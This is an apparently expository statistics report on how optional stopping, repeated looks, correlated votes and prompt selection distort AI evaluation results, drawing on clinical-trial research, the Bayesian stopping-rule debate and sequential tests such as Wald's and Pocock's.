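Many evaluators care only whether one particular model wins. A developer may stop when its own model is significantly ahead but keep collecting when the rival is. By symmetry, half of the 19.3% false positive rate for ten looks at the usual two-sided threshold comes from results that favour the developer's model. The developer therefore falsely claims a win at least 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single look. The true figure is slightly higher, because some contests that the rival first seemed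 to win later swing the other way. The developer makes fewer false claims in total than someone who would announce either winner, but all of them favour its own model. In the 13-vote example, an evaluator who also applied the same rule to B would declare a false winner 15.8% of the time.

Correlated votes can raise the false positive rate more than repeated looks do. Suppose that ten judges vote on each prompt and that votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1. The true standard error is then 1.38 times the one that assumes independent votes. An evaluator who assumes independence has a false positive rate of 15.5% at a single look, and a second look after an equal batch of new prompts raises it to about 24%.

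Adding votes on the same prompts is even worse. Two models might be equal over all possible prompts while A wins 52% of votes on the 50 the evaluator chose. With the same correlation of 0.1, a gap that large often arises by chance. More votes on those 50 prompts don't reduce the gap, but they do shrink the calculated standard error. The expected z-score rises from 0.9 at 500 votes to 2.8 at 5,000, so a false claim about prompts in general becomes likely within a few thousand votes. The claim would be correct if it were only about accuracy on those 50 prompts, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, because A really is better on them.

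### When the models really differ

One objection is that these false positives matter little in practice, because two different models are almost never exactly equal. If A is much better, any look will show it, and looking early lets the evaluator collect fewer votes.

This is right for large differences. Suppose A's true win rate is 70% and the evaluator in the 13-vote example can declare either model better. With four looks, the evaluator correctly picks A 48% of the time, compared with 42% for a single test at the end, and wrongly picks B only 0.4% of the time.

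Now suppose that A's true win rate is 52%. The null hypothesis is false, so there can be no false positive, but the evaluator can still announce the wrong winner. With a single test after 13 votes, the evaluator announces A as the winner 6.2% of the time and B 3.4% of the time. With four looks, these rates rise to 9.9% for A and 6.2% for B. Of the additional announcements, 43% name the worse model, only slightly better than the 50% expected from picking at random.

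Picking the wrong one of two closely matched models may do little harm to someone choosing a chatbot, but it matters more when the result supports a published ranking or a decision to pay more for the supposed winner. Adjacent models on a leaderboard are often too close to tell apart, as in the comparison that *evalci* re-analysed.

Exact equality is also more plausible when developers compare two versions of the same system, since a small change to a prompt or a safety filter may have no effect. Suppose a team tests 40 changes, of which 30 have no effect and 10 raise the win rate to 55%. If the team looks at the results for each change once, after 500 votes, it can expect to find about six real improvements and fewer than one false one. If it looks ten times, about three of the ineffective changes would look like improvements. Even if the extra looks also helped the team find all ten real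 improvements, about a fifth of the changes it adopted would do nothing.

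## How stopping on a result distorts the score

Stopping on a result can distort the score even when the announced winner is better. An estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions of the same procedure differs from the true value. Suppose A's true win rate is 52%, and the collector stops after 500 votes if A is significantly ahead. A significant lead requires at least 273 votes for A, so every collector who stops there reports a win rate of at least 54.6%. They are right that A is better, but they report a lead over an even split of at least 4.6 percentage points, when the true lead is 2.

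### Averaging scores and pooling votes

Two votes are enough to show where the bias comes from. A and B are equally good. The collector stops if A wins the first vote, and otherwise takes one more. Half of all such campaigns end after one vote, with A on 100%. A quarter end with one vote each, and a quarter with two votes for B. The average of A's vote shares is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100\%) + \tfrac{1}{4}(50\%) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0\%) = 62.5\%$$

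Pooling the votes instead gives A a score of 50%. A thousand campaigns produce about 1,500 votes, and A gets 750 of them, with 500 from the one-vote campaigns and 250 from the ties.

The votes themselves are sound, but the average of the shares is too high because it gives one-vote and two-vote campaigns the same weight, and A won all the one-vote campaigns. Pooling the votes gives each vote the same weight.

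Wald's identity, which Abraham Wald published in 1944, covers the general case. Let $\mu$ be the true win rate, $N$ the stopping time and $S_N$ the number of votes for A when collection stops. If the votes are independent with the same win rate and the average of $N$ is finite, then

$$\mathbb{E}[S_N] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[N]$$

The collector decides whether to take the tenth vote before seeing it, so the tenth votes that collectors do take favour A at the usual rate $\mu$. The same holds for every other position. In the example, the collector takes 1.5 votes on average and A gets an average of 0.75 of them, which is 50%.

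The identity concerns the average total and the average length. It doesn't imply that the average of $S_N/N$, the share a single campaign reports, equals $\mu$. A little algebra gives the difference exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_N}{N}\right] - \mu = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S_N/N,\;N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

The score is biased upward when high-scoring campaigns tend to be shorter, and downward when low-scoring ones do. In the two-vote example, the covariance between score and length is −0.1875, and dividing its magnitude by the average length of 1.5 votes gives the 12.5-point bias. Stopping at a target precision causes little bias in a close contest, because the length then hardly depends on the score. The length depends strongly on the score when annotators label an item until one side wins.

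Pooling works only with many campaigns, and it must include all of them, even the ones that went badly for A. The pooled share from just two of these campaigns still averages 56.25%, and pooling can't help an evaluator who has only one.

Under a more realistic rule, the collector checks the count once, after 500 votes, and stops if A has at least 273. Otherwise, the collector continues to 1,000 votes. The table gives approximate results for two true win rates.

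| | True win rate 52% | True win rate 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that stop at 500 votes | 13% | 59% |
| Average reported share if stopped at 500 | 55.6% | 56.5% |
| Average reported share if continued to 1,000 | 51.7% | 53.9% |
| Average over all campaigns | 52.2% | 55.4% |
| All votes pooled | 52.0% | 55.0% |

Over all campaigns, the bias is less than half a point. Among campaigns that stop early, it is 3.6 points when A's true win rate is 52% and 1.5 points when it is 55%. The reported share in those campaigns is almost the same in both cases, because the 273-vote threshold largely determines it. Statisticians call the bias over all campaigns unconditional and the bias among those that stop early conditional, and much of the argument about early stopping is about which one matters.

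### Testing until the first failure

A red-teamer who stops at the first failure after $N$ attempts might report a failure rate of $1/N$. If each attempt fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that the first failure comes at attempt $n$ is $p(1-p)^{n-1}$, and the average report is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

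| True failure rate | Average reported rate | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.3% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 25.6% | 2.6 times |
| 1% | 4.7% | 4.7 times |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.9 times |

Relative to the true rate, the exaggeration grows without limit as failures become rarer. At a true rate of 10%, one tester in ten sees a failure on the first attempt and reports 100%, which accounts for 10 of the 25.6 points in the average reported rate. Pooling the attempts corrects this too, since a thousand such testers find 1,000 failures in about 10,000 attempts, or about 10%.

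The biologist J. B. S. Haldane found a better estimator in 1945. The tester decides in advance to stop at the $r$-th failure, with $r$ at least 2, and reports

$$\hat{p} = \frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

Haldane's estimator in effect leaves out the last attempt, which the stopping rule guarantees to be a failure. A tester whose third failure comes on attempt 40 would report 2/39, or 5.1%, instead of the plain ratio of 3/40, or 7.5%. The estimator's average is exactly $p$, the true failure rate. The plain ratio is too high on average, although its bias shrinks as $r$, the number of failures needed to stop, grows. At a true rate of 10%, the plain ratio averages 25.6% when the tester stops at the first failure and 16.5% at the second.

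The formula doesn't work with only one failure, because it would always give zero. An unbiased estimate exists in that case, but it is 100% if the first attempt failed and 0% otherwise, which makes it useless in practice.

### Stopping while no failure has appeared

The opposite bias arises when testers stop because early results look good. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts and reports a failure rate of zero if none produces a failure, but otherwise continues to 100 attempts to see how serious the problem is and reports the rate over all 100. If the true failure rate is 5%, about 36% of testers will stop at 20 and report zero, and the average reported rate across all testers will be 3.6%.

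Zero is a poor estimate after 20 attempts, but an upper bound can still be informative. With no failures in $n$ independent attempts, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Twenty attempts without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most 13.9%. To claim a rate below 1% with the same confidence, the tester needs 299 attempts without a failure.

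Unlike the estimate of zero, this bound holds whatever made the tester stop, as long as the record is clean from the first attempt. If the true rate is 5%, the bound doesn't fall below 5% until the 59th clean attempt, so a tester can report a bound that is too low only after at least 59 attempts without a failure. The chance of getting that far is less than 5%, no matter when the tester chooses to stop.

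Restarting the count can invalidate the guarantee if a developer patches the safeguard after each failure and begins again from zero. If the patch works, a new count is appropriate because the safeguard has changed. But if the patches do nothing, each restart is another chance at a long run without failures, and with enough restarts one will occur by chance. The developer should therefore report the earlier series as well as the one without failures.

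### Clinical trials stopped early for benefit

Medical researchers have data on the size of the exaggeration. A committee monitoring a clinical trial may end it early when the new treatment looks clearly better, because continuing would deny that treatment to some patients. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the protocol for a large review of such trials, warns that stopping rules tend to end a trial at a "random high".

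The 2010 review *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit (truncated trials) with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but had not. It used relative risk, the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the truncated trials was 0.71 times that in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials showed that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the truncated trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit.

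The gap was largest in small trials. Ratios below 0.75 occurred in truncated trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Of the 91 truncated trials, 69 had a formal stopping rule, but this made no clear difference to the gap once the analysis adjusted for the number of events. A declared rule with a strict threshold can keep false positives at 5%, but it still stops the trial when the treatment looks unusually good.

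Several statisticians objected in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), a set of letters to the journal that had published the review. Berry, Carlin and Connor argued that the comparison was selective because each trial's results had determined its group. They likened it to moving the patients who did well into the treatment group afterwards and announcing that the treatment worked. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure, not of a subset of its results. They wrote that the bias is negligible across all trials run under a sensible stopping rule, and that leaving out the trials stopped early would itself create bias.

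In the voting example, where the true win rate is 55%, stopped campaigns average 56.5% and completed ones 53.9%. The 2.5-point gap (before rounding) overstates the exaggeration in stopped campaigns, because about one point of it comes from completed campaigns being too low. In *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, Schou and Marschner (2011) studied the effect of excluding trials that stopped early. According to *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, they put the bias in trials that reach their planned end at roughly 10–20% of the true effect, for adequately powered trials with one look halfway, and found that combining all trials is "essentially unbiased". Trials that stop for futility, meaning that the treatment seems unlikely to work, can substantially underestimate the effect, according to the same survey.

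In their reply to the letters, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori conceded that neither available comparison was perfect. Trials with a fixed size and no provision for early stopping would be the ideal comparison, but they are rare and hard to identify. When the review compared the truncated trials with all trials, including the truncated ones, the ratio was 0.85 instead of 0.71. The 0.85 figure understates the exaggeration because the benchmark includes the exaggerated results, while the 0.71 figure overstates it. The typical exaggeration is probably somewhere between the two.

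A simulation avoids the dispute because the true effect is known. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with one interim look each, using a panel's judgement of how often new drugs work and how well. About 47,000 stopped early. In these, the median observed reduction in risk was 54.8%, while the median true reduction was 38.6%. The treatment was harmful in only 0.6% of them, so committees would usually have been right to prefer it, even though the results tended to overstate its benefit.

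Raising the z-score at which the trial stopped from 2 to 4 reduced the median overestimate only from 15.7 to 11.1 percentage points. More data helped much more, and about 250 events kept the overestimate below 5 points. These figures depend on the panel's guesses, and Liu and Garrison found considerably larger overestimates when they assumed that fewer drugs work.

Early stopping causes only part of the inflation. When the simulated trials ran to completion with no interim looks, those that reached significance still overestimated the benefit by a median of 5.3 points. In an analysis of 23,551 real trials cited by Patra and Jha, estimates with the p-values most often reported as significant were exaggerated on average, and their 95% intervals covered the true effect only about 90% of the time. Looking only at significant results makes effects appear larger than they are, and early stopping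 makes this worse because it applies the same filter to smaller samples.

### Correcting the estimate

Statisticians have studied this bias less than false positives. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (2021) quotes US Food and Drug Administration guidance to that effect, and divides the methods for handling the bias into those that remove it and those that only reduce it.

An analyst can reduce this distortion by finding the true win rate at which the stopping rule would, on average, produce the observed share. In the voting example, this changes an observed 55.4% to 55.0%. The correction is small because it is based on the average distortion across all campaigns.

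The analyst can instead correct for the average among campaigns that stopped at 500 votes. An observed 56.5% then becomes 55%, 55.6% becomes 52%, and 55.3% becomes 50%. A difference of about six votes in 500 can therefore turn a solid lead into no lead. The correction is this sensitive because a result just past the threshold gives little information about how much better A is.

To remove the bias completely, the analyst can start with an estimate from data that would have been collected whatever the results. For example, the share in the first 500 votes is unbiased over all campaigns, but it ignores the second 500 when they are collected. Averaging that estimate over every order in which the votes could have arrived and led to the same final result is more efficient. Haldane's estimator comes from this procedure. The first attempt alone gives a crude but unbiased estimate of the failure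 rate, 1 if it failed and 0 if not. When the $r$-th failure comes on attempt $N$, the other $r-1$ failures are equally likely to be anywhere among the first $N-1$ attempts, so the chance that the first attempt was one of them is $(r-1)/(N-1)$.

An estimator that is unbiased overall can still be badly biased in the campaigns that stop early. When the true value is 55%, the first 500 votes average 56.5% in those campaigns. In simulations for *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022), estimates of a true effect of 0.10 averaged about 0.19 in the 15% of trials that stopped at the interim look. Estimators that were unbiased overall were too low in the trials that continued.

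Fresh data avoid the problem because the decision made at a look doesn't affect the votes that arrive after it. The share computed from those votes is unbiased, even among the campaigns that continued. But it is less precise, and *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* found a much wider spread for estimates that use only the second stage of a trial. AI evaluators can often collect fresh data more easily than doctors can. After stopping for any reason, they can collect a fixed number of new votes or run the model on new items, and report only those results. Unlike the other corrections, this works for optional stopping, where there is no known stopping rule, as long as the evaluators publish the new score whichever way it comes out.

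### When the choice is among prompts

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result in much the same way, and statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for developers who tune prompts on benchmark items and report the best prompt's score. Its method, SIREN, starts after the developer has finished searching and fixed a shortlist of prompts. It splits a separate pool of items in half ten times, each time using one half to determine how much weight each prompt gets and the other half to supply the scores. SIREN then averages the results and calculates confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in both the choice of prompt and the scores.

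Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with eleven open-weight models and two tuning methods on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Reporting the highest score on the evaluation pool gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and tuning method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference value.

That comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighting rule. The rule also favours high-scoring prompts only slightly, giving a prompt that scores ten points higher about 11% more weight. Much of the 1.0 to 3.1 points may therefore be the real difference between the best prompt and a typical one on the shortlist. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with fresh-data performance under its own rule, the average errors were 0.22 points for the highest score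 and 0.24 for SIREN. In a separate controlled study, the highest score overstated performance by more as the number of candidates grew, so the curse is real. But the MMLU-Pro results are weak evidence that it was large on that benchmark.

SIREN corrects for selection, not stopping. The developer has already run every prompt on the shortlist, and the number of evaluation items doesn't depend on the scores. If the developer ended the search because a prompt looked good, the separate evaluation items still give a fair score for the resulting shortlist. That no longer holds if the developer sees a disappointing SIREN score, goes back to tuning and tests the new shortlist on the same pool, because the evaluation items have then become part of the search. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended searches to future work.

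## Whether the stopping rule should change the conclusion

The corrections for early stopping are all based on the assumption that the reason for stopping affects what can be concluded from the votes. Many Bayesian statisticians reject this assumption and hold that the reason makes no difference, as long as the decision to stop was based only on the votes. Other statisticians think this is plainly wrong, and the two sides have argued about it since the mid-twentieth century.

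In the standard example, as in the earlier case of ten votes, the p-value depends on the sampling plan. A gets nine of twelve votes and B gets three, including the last. The one-sided p-value is 299/4096, or 7.3%, if the collector planned to take twelve votes, and 67/2048, or 3.3%, if the collector planned to stop at B's third vote.

### The likelihood principle

The likelihood is the probability of the observed result, treated as a function of the unknown quantity, here A's true win rate $\mu$. The two plans give

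$$L_{\text{12 votes}}(\mu) = 220\,\mu^9(1-\mu)^3, \qquad L_{\text{third loss}}(\mu) = 55\,\mu^9(1-\mu)^3$$

Each constant is the number of possible orders of the votes. The second is smaller because B's third vote has to come last. Each constant cancels when we compare two win rates, so under either plan the result is 4.8 times as probable with a win rate of 75% as with a win rate of 50%.

According to the likelihood principle, two results whose likelihoods differ only by a constant factor provide the same evidence about the unknown quantity. The argument against letting the stopping rule change the conclusion combines this principle with the premise that a rule based only on the observed votes changes the likelihood by no more than a constant factor. If both are true, the 9-to-3 result provides the same evidence under either plan.

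In 1963, the psychologists Edwards and Lindman and the statistician Savage wrote that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation" (quoted in *Optional stopping*, Rouder, 2014). They applied this even to a rule that the data are certain to satisfy eventually (passage reproduced by Error Statistics). *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) traces the idea to George Barnard's work in the 1940s and credits a 1988 book by Berger and Wolpert with the general link to the likelihood principle.

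Barnard also argued, more intuitively, that a collector's stopping plan is an intention in the collector's head, which nobody judging the experiment can inspect, so it can't be evidence about the thing under study. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), the record of a discussion at the University of London, Savage recalled Barnard telling him in 1952 that the stopping rule shouldn't change the conclusion. At the time, Savage thought it a scandal that a professional could propose an idea so obviously wrong, but by the time of the meeting he could hardly believe that anyone resisted it. Even so, he had never been comfortable with the argument about intentions and declined to use it.

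His caution seems right. An intention to stop at B's third vote also determines what the collector would have done if the votes had been different, and it needn't be private. If a script enforces the rule, anyone can read it there. So the case for ignoring the rule has to rest on the likelihood principle.

### How often the procedure misleads

Frequentist statisticians judge a procedure by how often it would mislead people who used it repeatedly. They can accept the second premise and reject the first. At the London meeting, Peter Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios don't depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against Bayesian methods. If someone deliberately stops when the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues similarly on her blog Error Statistics that a test isn't stringent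 if the researcher can keep trying until they reject the hypothesis.

Armitage then asked whether a Bayesian could also reach any conclusion by sampling for long enough. Savage said no, and gave the example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone who wants to show that the urn is mostly red keeps drawing balls, putting each one back, until the likelihood ratio in favour of mostly red passes 10. The ratio is $3^{r-b}$ after $r$ red and $b$ black draws, so red must get three ahead. If the urn is mostly black, the chance that red ever gets three ahead is 1 in 27, so most such attempts would go on forever.

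By then Barnard had moved to a position between the two. He still considered the stopping rule irrelevant when choosing among fully specified alternatives, like the two urns, but relevant when checking whether data fit a single hypothesis with no stated alternative. His example was a researcher who tests for extrasensory perception until the result is significant at one in ten thousand. Barnard would ignore the success rate and look at how long the researcher took to get that result, since a long wait would make the evidence very weak. Savage replied that the alternative was clear enough in this case, because if the effect exists, scores are a little above chance.

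### Calibrated on average over the prior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible win rates before any votes, and updates it to a posterior, the distribution after the votes. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses, with collection stopping at $N = n$ votes, the posterior is

$$p(\mu \mid \text{votes}, N=n) \;\propto\; p(\mu)\;\mu^{w}(1-\mu)^{l}\;P(N=n \mid \text{votes}, \mu)$$

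The last factor is the chance of stopping at that point given the votes. If the rule uses only the votes, they determine whether collection stops, so the factor is 1 whatever the win rate. If the collector also tosses a coin to decide whether to stop, the factor is one half for every win rate, so it cancels. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* gives the intuition that stopping at significance makes barely significant data more common, but under both hypotheses.

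Under either plan, the 9-to-3 result gives a 95.4% probability that A is better, assuming a flat prior, which treats all win rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

Probabilities are calibrated if they match the frequencies of events, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance. Posterior probabilities stay calibrated under any stopping rule that uses only the data, but this holds on average over the prior and may not hold for a particular parameter value.

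Suppose an analyst with a flat prior checks the result after every vote, up to 13 votes, and stops to announce a winner once the 95% credible interval (the middle 95% of the posterior) excludes 50%. The analyst can announce A as the winner at 5–0, 7–1 or 9–2. The posterior probability that A is actually worse is then 1.6%, 2.0% or 1.9% respectively.

| A's true win rate | Campaigns that announce a winner | Announcements that name the worse model |
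|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.6% | neither model is worse |
| 52% | 12.9% | 39% |
| 60% | 19.2% | 9.1% |
| 70% | 38.6% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 92.6% | less than 0.01% |
| Average over the flat prior | 54.8% | 1.7% |

The bottom row matches the analyst's stated probabilities, so the posterior is calibrated despite the constant checking. But when the better model's true win rate is 52%, the analyst names the worse model in 39% of announcements, while giving each announcement only about a 2% chance of being wrong. The overall error rate still matches the stated one because a flat prior makes lopsided contests common, and the analyst rarely names the wrong model in those.

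The same condition applies to scores. After a 5–0 start, the observed share is 100%, but the posterior mean under a flat prior is 85.7%. If true win rates really followed that prior, the campaigns that stopped at 5–0 would have an average true win rate of 85.7%, so the posterior mean would need no correction for early stopping.

Suppose the two models are exactly equal and the analyst can keep collecting votes indefinitely. As votes accumulate, the prior matters less and the credible interval becomes close to an ordinary confidence interval. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the interval will eventually exclude 50% with probability 1, so Armitage was right about this case. With ten equally spaced looks at large samples, the interval excludes 50% at least once roughly 19% of the time, about as often as repeated significance tests would find a difference.

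Savage answered that the analyst's prior had already ruled the case out, because any continuous prior gives exact equality a probability of zero, and a broad one gives near-equality very little. He conceded that someone determined enough would almost certainly convince the analyst that a very slightly negative quantity was positive. But because the analyst had started out almost sure that the quantity was not close to zero, Savage said, the analyst was "not unduly likely to be fooled".

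This defence depends on how accurate the prior is. A developer testing small changes to one system has good reason to expect many win rates near 50%, so a flat prior would describe those contests poorly. A developer with a record of past comparisons could check the prior against it.

### Bayes factors and a limit on false alarms

An analyst who thinks two models might be exactly equal can give that possibility its own prior probability. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the alternative hypothesis, averaged over its prior, divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. The analyst multiplies the prior odds by the Bayes factor to get the posterior odds. With a flat prior for the alternative, the 9-to-3 result has a Bayes factor of only 1.4 in favour of a difference. At the three points where the credible interval excluded 50%, the Bayes factors are 5.3, 3.6 and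 3.1. An analyst who began with even odds would give equality a probability of 16% to 24% at those points.

For a simple null hypothesis, one that fully specifies the probabilities, such as a win rate of exactly 50%, there is a limit on how often the Bayes factor can mislead. Let $P_0(x)$ and $P_1(x)$ be the probabilities of a complete sequence of votes $x$ under the null and the alternative. Averaging the Bayes factor $B_N$ over all the ways in which collection could end gives, if the null is true,

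$$\mathbb{E}_0[B_N] = \sum_x P_0(x)\,\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} = \sum_x P_1(x) \leq 1$$

Suppose there is no true difference, so the Bayes factor averages 1, and the collector stops as soon as it reaches $k$. If the probability of reaching $k$ were above $1/k$, those cases alone would raise the average above 1. The probability of ever reaching $k$ is therefore at most $1/k$, however often the collector looks. An evaluator who declares a difference only at a Bayes factor of 20 or more has a Type I error rate of at most 5%. A Bayes factor of this kind is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence for which this kind of limit holds at any stopping time.

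The limit can hold however long voting continues because the required z-score rises with the number of votes. With the flat alternative, a Bayes factor of 20 requires a z-score of about 3.5 at a thousand votes and 4.4 at a million. When the two models are equal, the peaks of the z-score grow more slowly than this threshold in the long run.

This protection has a drawback, which the statistician David Cox raised at the London meeting. Suppose A is ahead after a million votes with a z-score of 1.96, a share of about 50.1%. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.05, while the Bayes factor favours equality by about 117 to 1. It favours equality because, if the models differ, A's win rate is very close to 50.1%, and the flat prior gives that narrow range very little probability. Cox thought the Bayesian had partly prejudged the issue and answered a different question from whether the data were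 consistent with the null.

Savage accepted that such a prior is often a poor model of what people believe, but he did not think this justified a method incompatible with every prior. I. J. Good suggested a prior that becomes ever denser towards zero, so that a very large experiment could reveal a very small difference. This would partly answer Cox, but someone still has to decide how dense the prior should be.

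### Rouder's simulations and the reply

The dispute returned in psychology after *False-Positive Psychology* drew attention to optional stopping. Sanborn and Hills, among others, simulated Bayes factors and found that the choice of stopping rule could make evidence in a desired direction more likely. Rouder objected that they were judging Bayesian statistics by frequentist standards. He argued that the proper check was whether posterior odds of 3.5 to 1 meant that one hypothesis was 3.5 times as likely as the other to have produced the data.

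He simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, each with ten observations. Among the experiments whose posterior odds were close to 3.5 to 1 for no effect, 3,072 came from the first group and 858 from the second, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He then let each experiment continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations. The odds still matched the frequencies, as they did when he stopped at p-values below 0.05, although significance tests on the same data had a false positive rate of 11.5%.

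Rouder also tested an alternative hypothesis with a range of possible effects, drawing the true effect for each simulated experiment from the prior. De Heide and Grünwald focus on this step in their reply, *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*. They agree with his mathematics but ask what happens when the true effect is a fixed number and the prior is a default that nobody fully believes.

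Their main example is a Bayesian t-test of whether a fertilizer changes the average height of wheat. The default prior gives a lot of weight to large effects. In a similar case with corn, it implies a more than 1 in 20 chance that fertilizer would raise the average height from two metres to eight. When they fixed the effect at 0.3 standard deviations and used ten observations, the posterior odds were only slightly off. When they stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or at 25 observations, the posterior odds in experiments that ended early were substantially too high on average. Other effect sizes gave similar results.

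Some default priors make the conclusion depend directly on the stopping rule. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice for win rates, depends on how much information the experiment is expected to yield, and so on the sampling plan. With this prior, the 9-to-3 result gives a 3.9% probability that B is better if the plan was to collect twelve votes, but 2.5% if it was to stop at B's third vote. For the fixed plan, the prior also makes win rates within one point of 0% or 100% ten times as likely as those within one point of 50%. De Heide and Grünwald offered several Bayesians who use Jeffreys' prior a bet they should expect to profit from if they believed this, and most declined.

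Rouder's argument holds for an analyst who believes the prior. Analysts who publish evaluations rarely do, and their readers may hold different priors. De Heide and Grünwald's more useful finding is that a poor prior affects the conclusion more under optional stopping than with a fixed sample size. This applies to evaluation tools that stop on a Bayesian estimate, such as AISI's optstop.

### When Bayes factors keep their error rate

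The $1/k$ limit also has a condition that AI evaluations often fail to meet. If two models attempt separate trials, the null hypothesis is usually composite: their pass rates are equal, but the shared rate is unspecified. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) points out that the average of 1 then holds only when the data are averaged over the null's prior on the shared rate. At a particular pass rate, the Type I error rate may be above $1/k$.

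Hendriksen and colleagues prove that the limit holds throughout the null in some special cases. In the t-test, the unknown spread of the data only sets the scale, and with the right prior on it the limit holds whatever the spread. The stopping rule must also not depend on the units, which allows stopping when the Bayes factor reaches 20 but not when the sum of the squared observations does. A shared pass rate has no such symmetry, and *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* reports that a standard default Bayes factor for comparing two proportions doesn't keep the limit.

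Hendriksen and colleagues conclude that these guarantees matter less in exploratory work than in high-stakes decisions. A team choosing which prompt to try next could reasonably rely on posterior odds, but a developer claiming that a new model is no more dangerous than the last would need an error rate that doesn't depend on the developer's prior.

### When both sides care why collection stopped

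Both sides agree that the stopping rule matters if it depends on information the analyst doesn't have. Suppose the collector can see private complaints about A and, because of them, stops the vote with A ahead 9 to 3. The decision to stop is then evidence about A, and the factor $P(N=n \mid \text{votes}, \mu)$ depends on the win rate. If the collector would be four times as likely to stop there when A is the worse model, the flat-prior odds that A is better fall from about 21 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

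They also agree that unpublished results matter. Suppose a developer runs five separate campaigns of twelve votes and publishes only the best, which is 9 to 3 for model A. If the models are equal, at least one of the five campaigns gives A nine or more votes 31.5% of the time, so the single-campaign p-value of 7.3% no longer applies. The likelihood changes too. As the result of a single campaign, 9 to 3 is 4.8 times as probable at a win rate of 75% as at 50%. As the best of five, it is 2.8 times as probable at 50% as at 75%, because a model with a 75% win rate would usually get more than nine votes in its best campaign.

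If the developer published all sixty votes, a Bayesian could again ignore why each campaign ended. A reader who sees only the twelve votes has to guess how many other campaigns there were.

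## Planned looks and precision targets

Evaluators can look at results early and still control the error rate if they decide before collection starts when they will look and how strong the evidence must be to stop at each look. Abraham Wald's test from the 1940s allows a look after every vote. Medical statisticians later developed versions with a few looks, which suit AI evaluations because such evaluations usually run in batches.

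### Wald's two boundaries

Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two fully specified hypotheses. Suppose the null hypothesis is that A's win rate is 50% and the alternative is that it is 55%. After $w$ votes for A and $l$ for B, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.55}{0.50}\right)^{w}\left(\frac{0.45}{0.50}\right)^{l} = 1.1^{w} \times 0.9^{l}$$

Each vote for A raises the ratio by 10%, and each vote for B lowers it by 10%. The collector continues as long as

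$$\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} < \Lambda < \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the Type I error rate the collector will accept and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of missing a true win rate of 55%. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 10%, the boundaries are 0.105 and 18. The collector declares A better on reaching 18, and stops without declaring a difference on falling to 0.105. After 500 votes, collection continues if A has between 252 and 276. The 275 votes from the first example in this report give a ratio of 12.2, so they would not be enough to stop.

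The upper boundary limits false positives for the same reason that a Bayes factor does. Every sequence of votes that ends there is at least 18 times as probable with a 55% win rate as with a 50% one. About 90% of campaigns end at that boundary if the win rate is 55%, so at most about 5% (90% / 18) do if it is 50%.

A fixed-size test needs about 850 votes to achieve the same two error rates as Wald's test. Wald's test needs an average of about 410 votes if the win rate is 50% and 490 if it is 55%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer votes on average at either win rate.

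The test is less efficient when the true win rate lies between the two hypotheses. At a win rate of 52.5%, it needs about 680 votes on average, and more than a quarter of campaigns need over 850. The test has no upper limit on votes, so an evaluator with a budget has to add one.

### Five planned looks

A group sequential test has a planned set of looks at the data, each with a significance threshold stricter than the usual 0.05. Stuart Pocock's 1977 version uses the same threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 version starts with an extremely strict threshold and ends with one close to 0.05. Both keep the overall Type I error rate at 5%, whereas testing at 0.05 at each of five looks would raise it to 14.2%.

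The table applies both to a campaign with a look after every 100 votes.

| Votes so far | Pocock: p-value needed | Pocock: votes A needs | O'Brien–Fleming: p-value needed | O'Brien–Fleming: votes A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0158 | 63 | 0.000005 | 73 |
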